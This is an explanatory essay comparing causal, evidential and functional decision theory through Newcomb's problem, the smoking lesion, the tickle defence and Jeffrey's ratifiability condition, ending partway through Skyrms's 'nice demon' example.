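# Do causal and evidential decision theory coincide for self-knowing agents, and would that settle which counterfactuals are correct?

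## Causal and evidential decision theory, and the question of which counterfactual to use

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose between acts when their outcomes are uncertain. Most versions share the rule that an agent should choose an act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each outcome if the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two main rivals since the late 1970s, both use this rule but differ on how to interpret "if the agent performs the act".

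Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she will have had more fun if she doesn't study, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat the chance of passing as the same whether or not she studies. Suppose she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. She values passing without fun at 1, failing without fun at −8, passing with fun at 5 and failing with fun at −2. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. Both theories recommend studying, because it causes a pass and is also evidence of one.

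Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree about acts that are good or bad signs of things they cannot change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Paul Weirich illustrates the difference between evidence and causal influence with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, although the first toss does not affect the second.

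### Two readings of "if"

EDT uses ordinary conditional probability. The agent supposes it has learned that it performs act a, updates all its beliefs on that news, and works out how much utility to expect. The result is the conditional expectation

edt(a) = E(U | A=a),

where U is utility, A is the variable for the agent's act, and the bar means "given that". An agent who follows EDT takes the act it would be happiest to hear it was about to take. The definition needs only the agent's own probabilities, which Schwarz counts in its favour, since philosophers understand probability much better than they understand causation. It does require that the act have some probability above zero. The probability of X given a is the probability of X and a together, divided by the probability of a, and nobody can divide by zero.

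CDT treats the "if" as a supposition about what would happen. In 1972 the philosopher Robert Stalnaker suggested in a letter to David Lewis that an agent in state of doubt about S should look at the probability of the conditional "if I did a, S would be the case", and not at the probability of S given a. Allan Gibbard and William Harper worked out the proposal and published it in 1978. Philosophers call such conditionals counterfactuals, even when the "if" clause may turn out to be true, and CDT has leaned on them ever since. As Gallow (2024) observes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, every version except Brian Skyrms's has been explicitly counterfactual, and Skyrms accepts a counterfactual restatement of his own. The counterfactual expectation of an act is

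cdt(a) = E(U | do(A=a)).

The "do" means that the agent imagines something outside setting the act, so the act is no longer evidence about its causes.

The standard way to make this exact uses a Bayes network, a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and arrows run into it from its parents, the variables on which it directly depends. Each node has a table of probabilities for its values given its parents' values, and together the tables fix a probability for every possible state of the system. If the arrows also run from causes to effects, the diagram is a causal model and entails probabilities for counterfactual claims, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* explains. To compute do(A=a), the agent deletes all arrows into A (the altered graph that Hitchcock (2018) defines in his *Supplement to Causal Models*), sets A to a, and recalculates the probabilities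 of everything downstream, leaving those upstream unchanged.

EDT conditions on the act without deleting any arrows. Let k range over the possible states of everything the act does not influence. The two expectations are then

edt(a) = Σ P(k | A=a) · E(U | A=a, k)

cdt(a) = Σ P(k) · E(U | A=a, k).

The second line is essentially the formula that Skyrms and Lewis each proposed in the early 1980s. It differs from the first only in its weights, which are the agent's probabilities for the background before they are updated on the act rather than after. If the act carries no evidence about the background, the weights are the same in both lines, and so are the expectations.

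### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she predicted one-boxing and left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a version in which she has been right 99% of the time.

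With utility equal to dollars, EDT gives

edt(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

edt(two boxes) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

Taking one box has a much higher expected value under EDT. The predictor doesn't have to be very good, since with these prizes EDT favours one box whenever her accuracy is above 50.05%.

For CDT, picture a network in which the agent's disposition has one arrow to its act and another to the prediction, and the prediction has an arrow to the contents of the box. The do-operator deletes the arrow from disposition to act. After that the act carries no information about the box, and the probability that it is full stays at whatever the agent already believed. Call that p. Then

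cdt(one box) = 1,000,000p

cdt(two boxes) = 1,000,000p + 1,000.

The second box adds $1,000 whatever p is, so the agent should take both.

Schwarz illustrates the case for taking both boxes by imagining a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the agent to do well. She will advise taking both whether the box is full or empty, so the agent may as well do so without hearing her advice. An agent committed to EDT would pay to avoid learning what is in the box, because once it knew, it too would take both. The case for taking one box is that people who do so almost always leave with a million, while people who take both almost always leave with a thousand. Two-boxers answer that the predictor gave the one-boxers a better pair of options to begin with. Schwarz sees no consensus after more than fifty years.

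### Three constructions of the same supposition

Causal and evidential decision theorists can agree on all the actual facts, including that the predictor has left, that the contents of the opaque box will not change, and that her predictions match people's choices 99 times in 100. They disagree about what would be true if the agent took one box. There are at least three ways to construct that supposition, and the differences are easiest to see with an agent who is almost certain it will take both boxes and therefore thinks the opaque box has a 1% chance of being full.

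In the physical construction, the agent holds the past fixed, including the prediction, and changes only its act and the act's effects. The box keeps its 1% chance of being full, so one-boxing has an expected value of $10,000. This imagined situation is peculiar because the predictor has almost certainly made a mistake in it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point with a perfect predictor. A CDT agent that has just left with $1,000 will say that one-boxing would have left it with nothing, but that could only happen if a predictor that never errs had erred.

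In the evidential construction, the agent conditions on taking one box and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with that act. Given the act, the predictor is very probably right and the box very probably full, so taking one box has an expected value of $990,000. Conditioning preserves every correlation in the agent's beliefs, including those with no mechanism behind them.

Functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares's own proposal, uses the logical construction. The agent regards its decision as the output of a mathematical function, its decision algorithm, and supposes that this function has a different output. Under that supposition, anything that computes the function or models it accurately also gives the different output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both will display 7336 for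 6288 + 1048, though neither affects the other, and it would be odd to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's stayed the same. The predictor made her prediction by modelling the agent's algorithm, so the prediction changes with the supposed output, and taking one box is again worth $990,000.

| Construction | What the agent lets vary | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical (CDT) | The act and its effects | $10,000 | $11,000 |
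| Evidential (EDT) | Everything correlated with the act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Logical (FDT) | Everything that depends on the algorithm's output | $990,000 | $11,000 |

Formally, FDT performs the same surgery as CDT, but on the node for the algorithm's output instead of the node for the physical act. This report uses "CDT in the broad sense" for any rule, including FDT, that ranks acts by counterfactual expectations, whether the counterfactuals are physical, logical or of some other kind. "CDT" alone refers to the narrow version, which holds fixed everything the act does not cause. Philosophers disagree about how far the label should extend. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz recounts an exchange in which Dorr defends a version of CDT stated in terms of counterfactuals. In the cases at issue, that version recommends the same acts that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, prefers.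 Ahmed objects that a theory built on non-causal dependence should not be called CDT. Whatever the theory is called, its recommendations depend on which counterfactuals it uses.

FDT has to evaluate counterfactuals whose antecedents are logically impossible. If the algorithm in fact outputs "two boxes", it is logically impossible for it to output "one box", and the standard theories of counterfactuals make every conditional with an impossible antecedent trivially true. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as a technical rather than a philosophical difficulty. They also grant that nobody has shown how to infer from observation which things depend on the algorithm's output. Their formula takes the graph of those dependencies as given.

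In Newcomb's problem, dominance restates the physical construction of the counterfactual and gives it no separate support. Two-boxers may feel that dominance settles the matter, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each state the opaque box might be in, but this comparison already holds the contents of the box fixed while the act changes. An FDT agent instead holds fixed the link between algorithm and prediction, and finds that one-boxing comes out ahead. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that every construction has its own notion of dominance, and they are right at least about Newcomb's problem.

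### Why the choice looks open

The meaning of "if" does not obviously pick out one way to construct a counterfactual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) traces the problem to Nelson Goodman, who asked in 1947 why it is true that an unused match would have lit if someone had struck it. We assume that the air would still have contained oxygen and the match would still have been dry, but not that the room would still have been dark. Goodman could find no way to say which facts to hold fixed without appealing to further counterfactuals. The choice seems to depend largely on context. We may say of a friend sitting on the edge of a roof that if he jumped he would die, or that if he had jumped he would have put up a net first, and both sound right. The second is a "backtracking" counterfactual, because it revises the past to fit the supposition, and "if I took one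 box, she would have predicted it" has the same form.

A further reason concerns the agent's position. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it is trying to affect. For the player, the game is a function from button presses to images, so it makes sense to ask what any sequence of presses would produce. The embedded agent has no such function to consult. Its choice is another fact about the world, and only one choice ever takes place. Someone who writes down a decision problem has already separated the agent from its environment, so different agents can be substituted into the problem. An embedded agent has to make that separation itself, and nothing it observes shows where the boundary is.

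All three constructions in the table assign the same value, $11,000, to the act our agent is going to perform. They differ only in the value they assign to the act it won't perform, and it will never see how that act turns out. If it takes both boxes and finds $1,000, that result doesn't count against any of the three.

Copies make the difficulty worse. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms and each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and its twin gets nothing. The twin's choice corresponds to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, so CDT recommends defecting while EDT and FDT recommend cooperating. Demski and Garrabrant say the issue is where the agent draws the boundary around "yourself", which determines whether it controls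 only its own hand or its twin's as well. They also ask whether any counterfactuals are correct. They allow that there may be none, but they do not think this would end the inquiry, because intelligent agents do somehow reach decisions, and calling their counterfactuals subjective does not explain how.

### Screening off and the smoking lesion

The freedom to choose would matter much less if the rival constructions returned the same numbers. Whether they can do so depends largely on a notion from probability theory. T screens off L from A when, once T is known, A carries no further evidence about L:

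P(L | T, A) = P(L | T).

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm, but it gives no further evidence to someone who already knows the air pressure. In this sense, the pressure screens off the storm from the barometer. Let A be an agent's act and L a hidden state that the agent cares about but cannot influence. If the agent knows a fact T about itself that screens off L from A, then A gives the agent no further evidence about L. The weights in the two formulas above then match, so EDT and CDT agree.

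The traditional test case is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Skyrms. A similar idea came earlier from tobacco companies, which, Schwarz recounts, suggested in the 1950s that smoking and cancer go together only because a genetic disposition causes both. In the test case, a lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy smoking, and who cannot tell whether it has the lesion, has to decide whether to smoke. CDT recommends smoking, since abstaining will not remove a lesion. EDT at first sight recommends abstaining, since smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion.

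In the smoking case, FDT gives the same advice as CDT. The lesion does not model anyone's algorithm, so the chance of cancer does not change when the agent supposes a different output. The evidential and logical constructions gave identical numbers in Newcomb's problem, but they differ here. Many people find EDT's advice in this case absurd, and its defenders have long answered that the advice depends on the agent's ignorance of itself. They argue that the craving screens off the lesion from the act, so an agent that notices its own craving learns nothing more about the lesion from choosing to smoke. This argument is known as the tickle defence.

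### What it would mean for the theories to agree

Abram Demski generalised this line of thought in a series of essays begun in 2017. His short summary of the series, *CDT=EDT?*, says he set out to examine his reasons for thinking that decision theory needs causation. He found grounds to reject all the arguments that had seemed to favour CDT, and found that EDT did not always do what people claimed in problems like Newcomb's. He came to think that the two are the same theory in the cases of most interest. This report uses "the CDT=EDT thesis" to mean the claim that they agree for agents with enough self-knowledge.

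The two theories can agree in several senses. The weakest is agreement in choice, where both permit the same acts, even if they assign those acts different values. For example, if Newcomb's predictor is only 50.02% accurate, EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. But for an agent almost certain to take both, taking one box is worth $500,200 according to EDT and $499,800 according to CDT.

For the two theories to agree in value, cdt(a) must equal edt(a) for every available act, including the acts the agent does not choose. The unchosen acts cause the difficulty. With the 99% predictor, both theories assign the same value to the act the agent in the table performs, but their values for the other act differ by $980,000.

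Agreement between two decision theories on the values of acts in a given problem cannot establish that there is only one correct way to construct counterfactuals. EDT and FDT agree on the value of each act in Newcomb's problem, but the smoking lesion problem shows that they construct counterfactuals differently.

In *Mixed strategy ratifiability implies CDT=EDT* (2017), Demski proved that, for a certain class of Bayes networks, an agent who knows its own policy may choose the same things under either theory. He then drew what he called a more radical conclusion, that "there is basically one notion of counterfactual available". Both theories arrive at this notion given enough introspection. He accepted that it performs poorly by some standards, since an agent using it tends to take both boxes against an imperfect predictor and to defect against a twin. He thought those problems called for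 other tools, such as choosing a whole policy in advance, rather than better counterfactuals. He later added a note at the top of the essay saying he had become much less optimistic about its general thrust.

If the conclusion were right, we would seem free to choose between ways of constructing counterfactuals only because we were imagining agents who know too little about themselves. We therefore need to ask separately how closely CDT and EDT agree for self-knowing agents, and whether any amount of agreement between them could show that only one counterfactual is correct.

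## Knowing the cause of one's own choice: the tickle defence

The tickle defence is the simplest argument that EDT and CDT recommend the same act to an agent who knows itself. A tickle is an introspectible state, such as a craving, through which a hidden cause influences the act. Arif Ahmed sets out the argument's two premises in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014). The first, which he calls mental causation, is that the hidden cause leads to the act only through the beliefs and desires the agent has before it decides. The second, transparency, is that the agent knows those beliefs and desires well enough that its act gives it no further evidence about them. If both are true, the act gives the agent no further evidence about the hidden cause either, and EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

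### The smoking lesion in numbers

Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion. The craving occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 10% of people without it. People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the craving and 0.1 if they don't, and the lesion influences smoking in no other way. An agent that knows these figures, but has not noticed whether it has the craving, can calculate

P(smoke | lesion) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

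P(smoke | no lesion) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17

P(lesion | smoke) = (0.2 × 0.73) / (0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.17) ≈ 0.52

P(lesion | abstain) = (0.2 × 0.27) / (0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.83) ≈ 0.08.

Suppose the pleasure of smoking is worth 10 and the lesion, with the cancer it brings, is worth −100. EDT values smoking at about 10 − 52 = −42 and abstaining at −8, so it recommends abstaining. CDT uses the lesion's 20% base rate for both acts, so it values smoking at 10 − 20 = −10 and abstaining at −20, and recommends smoking.

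Now suppose the agent notices that it has the craving. The probability of the lesion becomes

P(lesion | craving) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69,

and it stays there whether the agent smokes or abstains. Both theories now value smoking at −59 and abstaining at −69. The craving is worse news than smoking would have been, but the agent has already had that news and can't undo it by abstaining. The two theories agree in value here, and not merely in choice.

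An agent that follows EDT will certainly smoke once it knows about its craving, so the figure of 0.8 can only describe other people, who decide in various ways. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* calls the original problem ill-posed and tries to repair it with agents who do not know their own utility functions. Removing this self-knowledge brings back the conflict between the theories.

### Eells and the metatickle

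Hidden causes do not always produce a feeling as obvious as a craving. Ellery Eells argued in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982) that in every such case, a rational agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and desires can take the craving's place. He assumed that a common cause can make a rational person perform an act only by giving that person beliefs and desires that favour the act over the alternatives, and that the agent believes this about itself. An agent that knows its beliefs, desires and decision rule therefore learns nothing more about the common cause from its act. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains that Eells called such a fact about the agent's own beliefs and desires a metatickle.

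Metatickles can change while the agent deliberates. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes Eells's later account, in which the agent works out the conditional expectation of each act and finds itself leaning towards one. That leaning is new evidence about what sort of agent it is. The agent updates on it, recalculates, perhaps leans differently, and continues until nothing changes. Eells held that by then the agent's acts would no longer be evidence about anything they do not cause.

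To extend the argument to Newcomb's problem, Eells needed a common cause of the choice and the prediction. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, that cause is the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its own beliefs and desires should think the opaque box equally likely to be full whichever act it considers, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

This step is harder than the one about smoking. The screening off has to be almost perfect because, as the threshold of 50.05% accuracy implies, EDT favours one box as long as one-boxing raises the probability of the million by more than a tenth of a percentage point. The agent's self-knowledge also has to cover whatever the predictor used, and some accounts of the problem rule this out. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating, including a felt inclination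 towards one box, should change its estimate of the predictor's accuracy for either act. If that accuracy is R, the box is full with probability R given one-boxing and 1 − R given two-boxing. These are equal only when R is one half, so an agent whose metatickle screens off the prediction cannot also believe that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever act the agent chooses. Eells has to say that a fully self-aware agent never faces the problem Neal describes.

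Brian Skyrms raised a different difficulty, which Huttegger reconstructs. Let x be the agent's current probability of taking both boxes. Suppose that x rises while two-boxing has the higher conditional expectation and falls while one-boxing has it. Suppose also, in the spirit of Eells, that the act's evidence about the box disappears as the agent becomes certain of either act. For example, let one-boxing raise the probability of the million by 3.2x(1 − x), which is 80 percentage points when the agent is evenly undecided. An undecided agent then leans towards one box. As it grows surer of one-boxing, the evidence weakens. When x has fallen to about 0.0003, the evidence adds only $1,000 to the expectation of one-boxing, which matches the extra $1,000 from two-boxing, so the acts tie. Deliberation stops there, with the agent 99.97% sure that it will take one box. Only an agent that starts more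 than 99.97% sure of taking both boxes would become certain of taking both.

Huttegger answers that the agent has no reason to stop deliberating at a tie, because its act is still evidence about the box and so it still has something to learn about itself. In his models, the probability of the million given one-boxing and the probability of the million given two-boxing move towards each other throughout deliberation. The agent may lean towards one-boxing for a while, but the advantage of one-boxing keeps shrinking, and eventually the agent starts moving towards two-boxing. Almost every starting point leads to certainty of two-boxing.

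The models assume that self-examination removes the correlation, so EDT takes both boxes. Huttegger accepts that self-examination may fail to do this. An agent may believe that the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does, and then no amount of introspection will screen off the prediction. He describes such an agent as lacking "integrity", meaning that it does not think its choice depends purely on its beliefs, its desires and the decision rule it endorses. Huttegger finds nothing obviously irrational in this position, though it may be uncomfortable, and it seems a natural view to take of a predictor that has been right 99% of the time.

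Frank Ramsey made a more sweeping claim, that for the person deciding, a present act of will is irrelevant to any past event. If so, EDT always recommends two boxes, and the metatickle is unnecessary. Ahmed rejects the arguments for this view in his last chapter, and Schwarz, in *A dutch book against CDT?*, agrees. The best argument they find is that for someone deliberating, "what will I do?" is the same question as "what should I do?", and the past often has no bearing on what one should do. Schwarz replies that the questions differ for anyone who doubts their own rationality. Moreover, the hypothesis that a reliable predictor foresaw one-boxing makes one-boxing more likely but gives no reason to do it.

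Evidentialists use the tickle defence for two purposes. Eells used it to try to show that EDT and CDT recommend the same choice in every case, including Newcomb's problem. Ahmed uses it only for medical cases like the smoking lesion, and defends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. His version protects EDT from a counterexample but doesn't show that the two theories coincide.

### Where the premises give out

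Mental causation fails if the lesion can affect the act other than through desire. Suppose that among people with the craving, 90% of those with the lesion smoke and 60% of those without it do, because the lesion also weakens resolve after someone decides to abstain. About 81% of people with the craving then smoke, nearly the same as before. But for an agent that knows it has the craving, the probability of the lesion is now 0.77 given smoking and 0.36 given abstaining, so with the utilities above, EDT recommends abstaining.

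Ahmed replies that realistic lesions would work by changing what people want, as do the causes we know about, such as the effect of earlier smoking on the brain's reward system. This is plausible for many addictions, but as an empirical claim it can't show that EDT and CDT agree in every possible case. It also leaves out causes that affect how the agent reasons. If a lesion inclined people towards EDT itself, and through EDT towards abstaining or smoking, their choice would give them evidence about the lesion that knowing their cravings would not. Eells's requirement that the agent know its own decision rule is meant to cover this possibility. Paul Horwich objected that an agent may know that its choice comes from its beliefs and desires and still doubt that it chooses by maximising expected utility. Its choice would then be evidence about how it works, and so about the prediction.

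Fairly reliable introspection is not enough for transparency. Suppose that in the original case, where the lesion acts only through the craving, the agent's introspection is right 90% of the time. When it seems to the agent that it has the craving, its act is still considerable evidence about whether it does.

| What the agent knows about its craving | Probability of lesion if it smokes | Probability of lesion if it abstains | EDT's values for smoking and abstaining |
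|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.08 | −42 and −8 |
| It seems to have one, and such impressions are 90% reliable | 0.67 | 0.30 | −57 and −30 |
| It certainly has one | 0.69 | 0.69 | −59 and −69 |

Introspection that is right nine times in ten closes less than a fifth of the gap between the two probabilities. With these utilities, EDT does not recommend smoking until the agent's impressions are about 98.6% reliable, so a small amount of self-ignorance can lead to a large disagreement between EDT and CDT. The threshold would be lower if the pleasure of smoking mattered more compared with the lesion. Ahmed usually calculates such thresholds for his own examples instead of assuming certainty.

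David Lewis made this a general objection in 1981. He conceded that the tickle defence works for a fully rational agent, if rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought a decision theory should also advise agents who are only partly rational. Something besides beliefs and desires may influence their choices, or they may be unable to tell how strong their beliefs and desires are until they act. We can still ask what it would be rational for such an agent to do, and Lewis thought EDT would give the wrong answer. Sobel points out that Eells himself said it was desirable for a decision theory to apply to less sophisticated agents.

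Huttegger replies that CDT is demanding too, since an agent has to weigh every relevant causal hypothesis before using it, and many agents can't. He also argues that to find out which theory is the better guide, we should compare them as applied by an agent fully able to follow them. Finally, he draws on Robert Stalnaker's suggestion that introspective access is less demanding than it sounds, because beliefs about one's own beliefs may be as unconscious and inarticulate as the beliefs themselves.

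I do not think the comparison with CDT answers Lewis's objection, because a lack of self-knowledge affects the two theories differently. An agent that cannot detect its own cravings can still follow CDT in the smoking lesion problem and smoke, whereas EDT recommends that it abstain. The objection is weaker against the CDT=EDT thesis, which concerns only agents with enough self-knowledge. For such agents, Lewis grants much of what the thesis requires.

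Sobel argues that the defence can fail even when it removes the correlation. In his Popcorn Problem, someone in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He is also nearly sure that a subliminal message on the screen will make him go and get some if, and only if, there is popcorn. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Going when there is none would be very bad, so on his present beliefs he should stay in his seat, as CDT recommends. EDT recommends going. Suppose he now deliberates as Eells describes. He leans towards going, takes the leaning as evidence that there is popcorn, and leans further. Eventually he is nearly certain both that he will go and that there is popcorn whether he goes or not. His act is then no longer evidence about whether there is popcorn, but EDT still recommends going.

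By this stage, CDT and EDT would recommend the same act given the man's new beliefs. Sobel objects to how he reached those beliefs. An evidentialist might answer that a leaning produced by calculation is no sign of a subliminal message, so the man should not have updated on it as he did. That answer is reasonable, but it requires him to know where his leaning came from as well as which act he leans towards. The source of the leaning did not matter to CDT in Newcomb's problem, because taking both boxes is better by $1,000 whatever the agent believes about the opaque box.

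### Paying to manage the news

Lewis also objected that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Newcomb's problem is a poor test of this objection, because many people think one-boxing is right, and FDT recommends it for reasons unrelated to news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case without a predictor in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light that is red with probability 90% if the coin landed tails and 10% if it landed heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he responds to every red light in the same way. He now sees a red light.

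If John does not pay, he should be 90% confident that he will be tortured. If he pays, he learns that he is someone who pays, and that the light in front of him may be red only because he paid in the previous round. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, and his confidence falls to about 86.7%. (This figure is for a version in which one light is bright and the other dim, which avoids a dispute about how to update on evidence one might have twice.) Torture is so much worse than losing a dollar that EDT recommends paying. But paying has no effect on the coin, and people who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, so CDT and FDT both recommend that he keep his money.

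Ahmed proposes a narrower meaning for the charge, on which a theory is ostrich-like if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT does not recommend that, and Isaacs and Levinstein accept this. But they maintain that paying the dollar is foolish whatever we call it, which seems right.

They also argue that the tickle defence doesn't help John, because he has no craving to notice beforehand. His evidence comes from the choice itself, since whatever he does now he also does in the other round. This is right about cravings and other ordinary tickles. But if John already knew his policy for red lights and allowed a small chance of departing from it this time, paying now would be no evidence about whether he paid before. Under EDT, he should then keep the dollar.

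Benya Fallenstein had constructed a similar case on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Fallenstein reasoned that an AI system would know its own utility function, and so would get the smoking lesion right even if it followed EDT. In the new case, an EDT agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A trustworthy researcher, who can find out about the scandal and is extremely good at predicting the agent, asks it for money only if there is no scandal and she predicts that it will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. Once the request arrives, paying is strong evidence that there is no scandal and refusing is strong evidence that there is one, so EDT pays. Being an agent that pays raises the chance of receiving the request from 0.4% to 99.6%, but does not make the scandal any less likely.

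Knowing its utility function does not remove the correlation between paying and there being no scandal, because the researcher's request depends on what the agent's algorithm will output. Knowing that output in advance would remove it. If the agent knew it was disposed to pay, it would conclude from the request that there was no scandal and that it had nothing to gain by paying. If it knew it was disposed to refuse, it would conclude that there was a scandal and that paying now would not prevent it. It would refuse in both cases. But an agent normally finds out what its algorithm outputs by running it, and running it is how the agent decides.

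Even this defence fails in a variant from *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). An honest and all-knowing predictor tells a smoker that either the smoker has the lesion and will smoke, or does not have the lesion and will not smoke. Because the announcement links the lesion to the act itself without exception, an agent certain of it must assign the lesion probability 1 given smoking and 0 given abstaining, whatever else the agent knows about its desires, beliefs or policy. An EDT agent therefore abstains, while a CDT agent smokes.

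This variant needs a predictor the agent believes to be infallible. For John and the share-trading agent, knowing which way they were going to choose would be enough. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that EDT would probably give John different advice if it also required his choice to be ratifiable, that is, to still look best once he supposes he has made it. They set the requirement aside, partly because in some problems it rules out every available act.

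## Choices that survive being known: ratifiability

Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its standard form, came to see Newcomb's problem as a real difficulty for the theory. In the 1983 second edition, he added the requirement that a choice be ratifiable. His slogan, which Sobel quotes, was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, the agent first discards every unratifiable act, then takes whichever remaining act has the highest expected utility.

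### Deciding on an act and performing it

Jeffrey's condition relies on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. Let δa stand for the agent's final decision to perform a. An agent that has decided on a will almost certainly perform it, but a stroke or a passing truck might intervene, so the agent can still ask what to expect if it performed b instead. Act a is ratifiable if, for every available act b,

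E(U | A=a, δa) ≥ E(U | A=b, δa).

We suppose the same decision on both sides and vary only the act performed. A change of mind does not count as a slip, because δa is the final decision.

Suppose that Newcomb's predictor foresees decisions with 99% accuracy but cannot foresee slips. The expected values are then as follows.

| Supposed decision | Chance that the opaque box is full | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both |
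|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Ordinary EDT compares the $990,000 in the top row with the $11,000 in the bottom row and recommends taking one box. Jeffrey's condition only allows comparisons within a row. An agent that has decided to take one box would do better if it failed to carry out that decision and took both. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable, but two-boxing is.

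The decision has to screen off the prediction from the act, as the craving does in the tickle defence. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which it does not, and Sobel works through it. Two very similar prisoners can each confess or stay silent. They get four years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent, while a lone confessor goes free and the other gets ten years. If their slips in carrying out their decisions are independent, confessing is the only ratifiable choice. But suppose that anything that made one prisoner slip would make the other slip in the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess then expects four years if he does, and only one year if he slips and stays silent, because the other would slip too. Silence is then the only ratifiable choice. Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess, and by the time the second edition went to press he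 had stopped regarding ratifiability as a general solution.

Sobel finds this case rather far-fetched, since both prisoners would hardly have a stroke at once, but he thinks its possibility is enough to refute the rule. He considers his own Popcorn Problem more natural. If the man in the cinema decided to stay in his seat and then found himself walking to the lobby, he would suspect that the subliminal message had overridden his decision, and so that there was popcorn after all. So if he has decided to stay, going looks better than staying. The decision to stay is therefore unratifiable, even though CDT recommends it.

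### Skyrms's reading

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a definition that does not depend on slips. Let k again range over the possible states of everything the act does not influence. The causal expectation of b, on the supposition that the agent chooses a, is

cdt(b | a) = Σ P(k | A=a) · E(U | A=b, k).

Act a is ratifiable if cdt(a | a) is at least as high as cdt(b | a) for every act b. The agent first updates its beliefs about the background on the news that it will do a. It then holds those beliefs fixed and compares the acts as CDT would. Correlated slips no longer matter, so confessing is again the only ratifiable choice in van Fraassen's case. In the Popcorn Problem, both going and staying are ratifiable.

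An agent that chooses a ratifiable act and becomes certain of it has exactly the beliefs that the definition of ratifiability uses, and by those beliefs the act has the highest causal expectation. Skyrms proves that this also holds when deliberation changes the probabilities of the background given each act, provided that the changes are continuous and the chosen act stays ratifiable for some time up to the moment when the agent becomes certain of it. If another act were better at that moment, it would also have been better slightly earlier, so the chosen act would already have been unratifiable. On this reading, Jeffrey's rule selects acts that CDT recommends to an agent that has updated on its own choice.

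This supports the CDT=EDT thesis less than it may seem to, because the definition of ratifiability contains a causal comparison. To apply it, the agent must already know which facts its acts cannot influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to do without such knowledge. Skyrms remarks that an agent that knows this can find the right act more simply by maximising causal expected utility.

The result also does not make the two theories agree on the value of every act. When the agent becomes certain of a, cdt(a) and edt(a) are equal, but the conditional expectations of the other acts are undefined because those acts have probability zero. Skyrms therefore asks what values these expectations approach as the agent nears certainty. He imagines a "nice demon" who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and arranges a reward for that act. If the prediction is right, act 1 pays 1 and act 2 pays 2.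 If it is wrong, the agent gets nothing. The agent is certain that the demon is right and starts out 90% confident that it will choose act 1.

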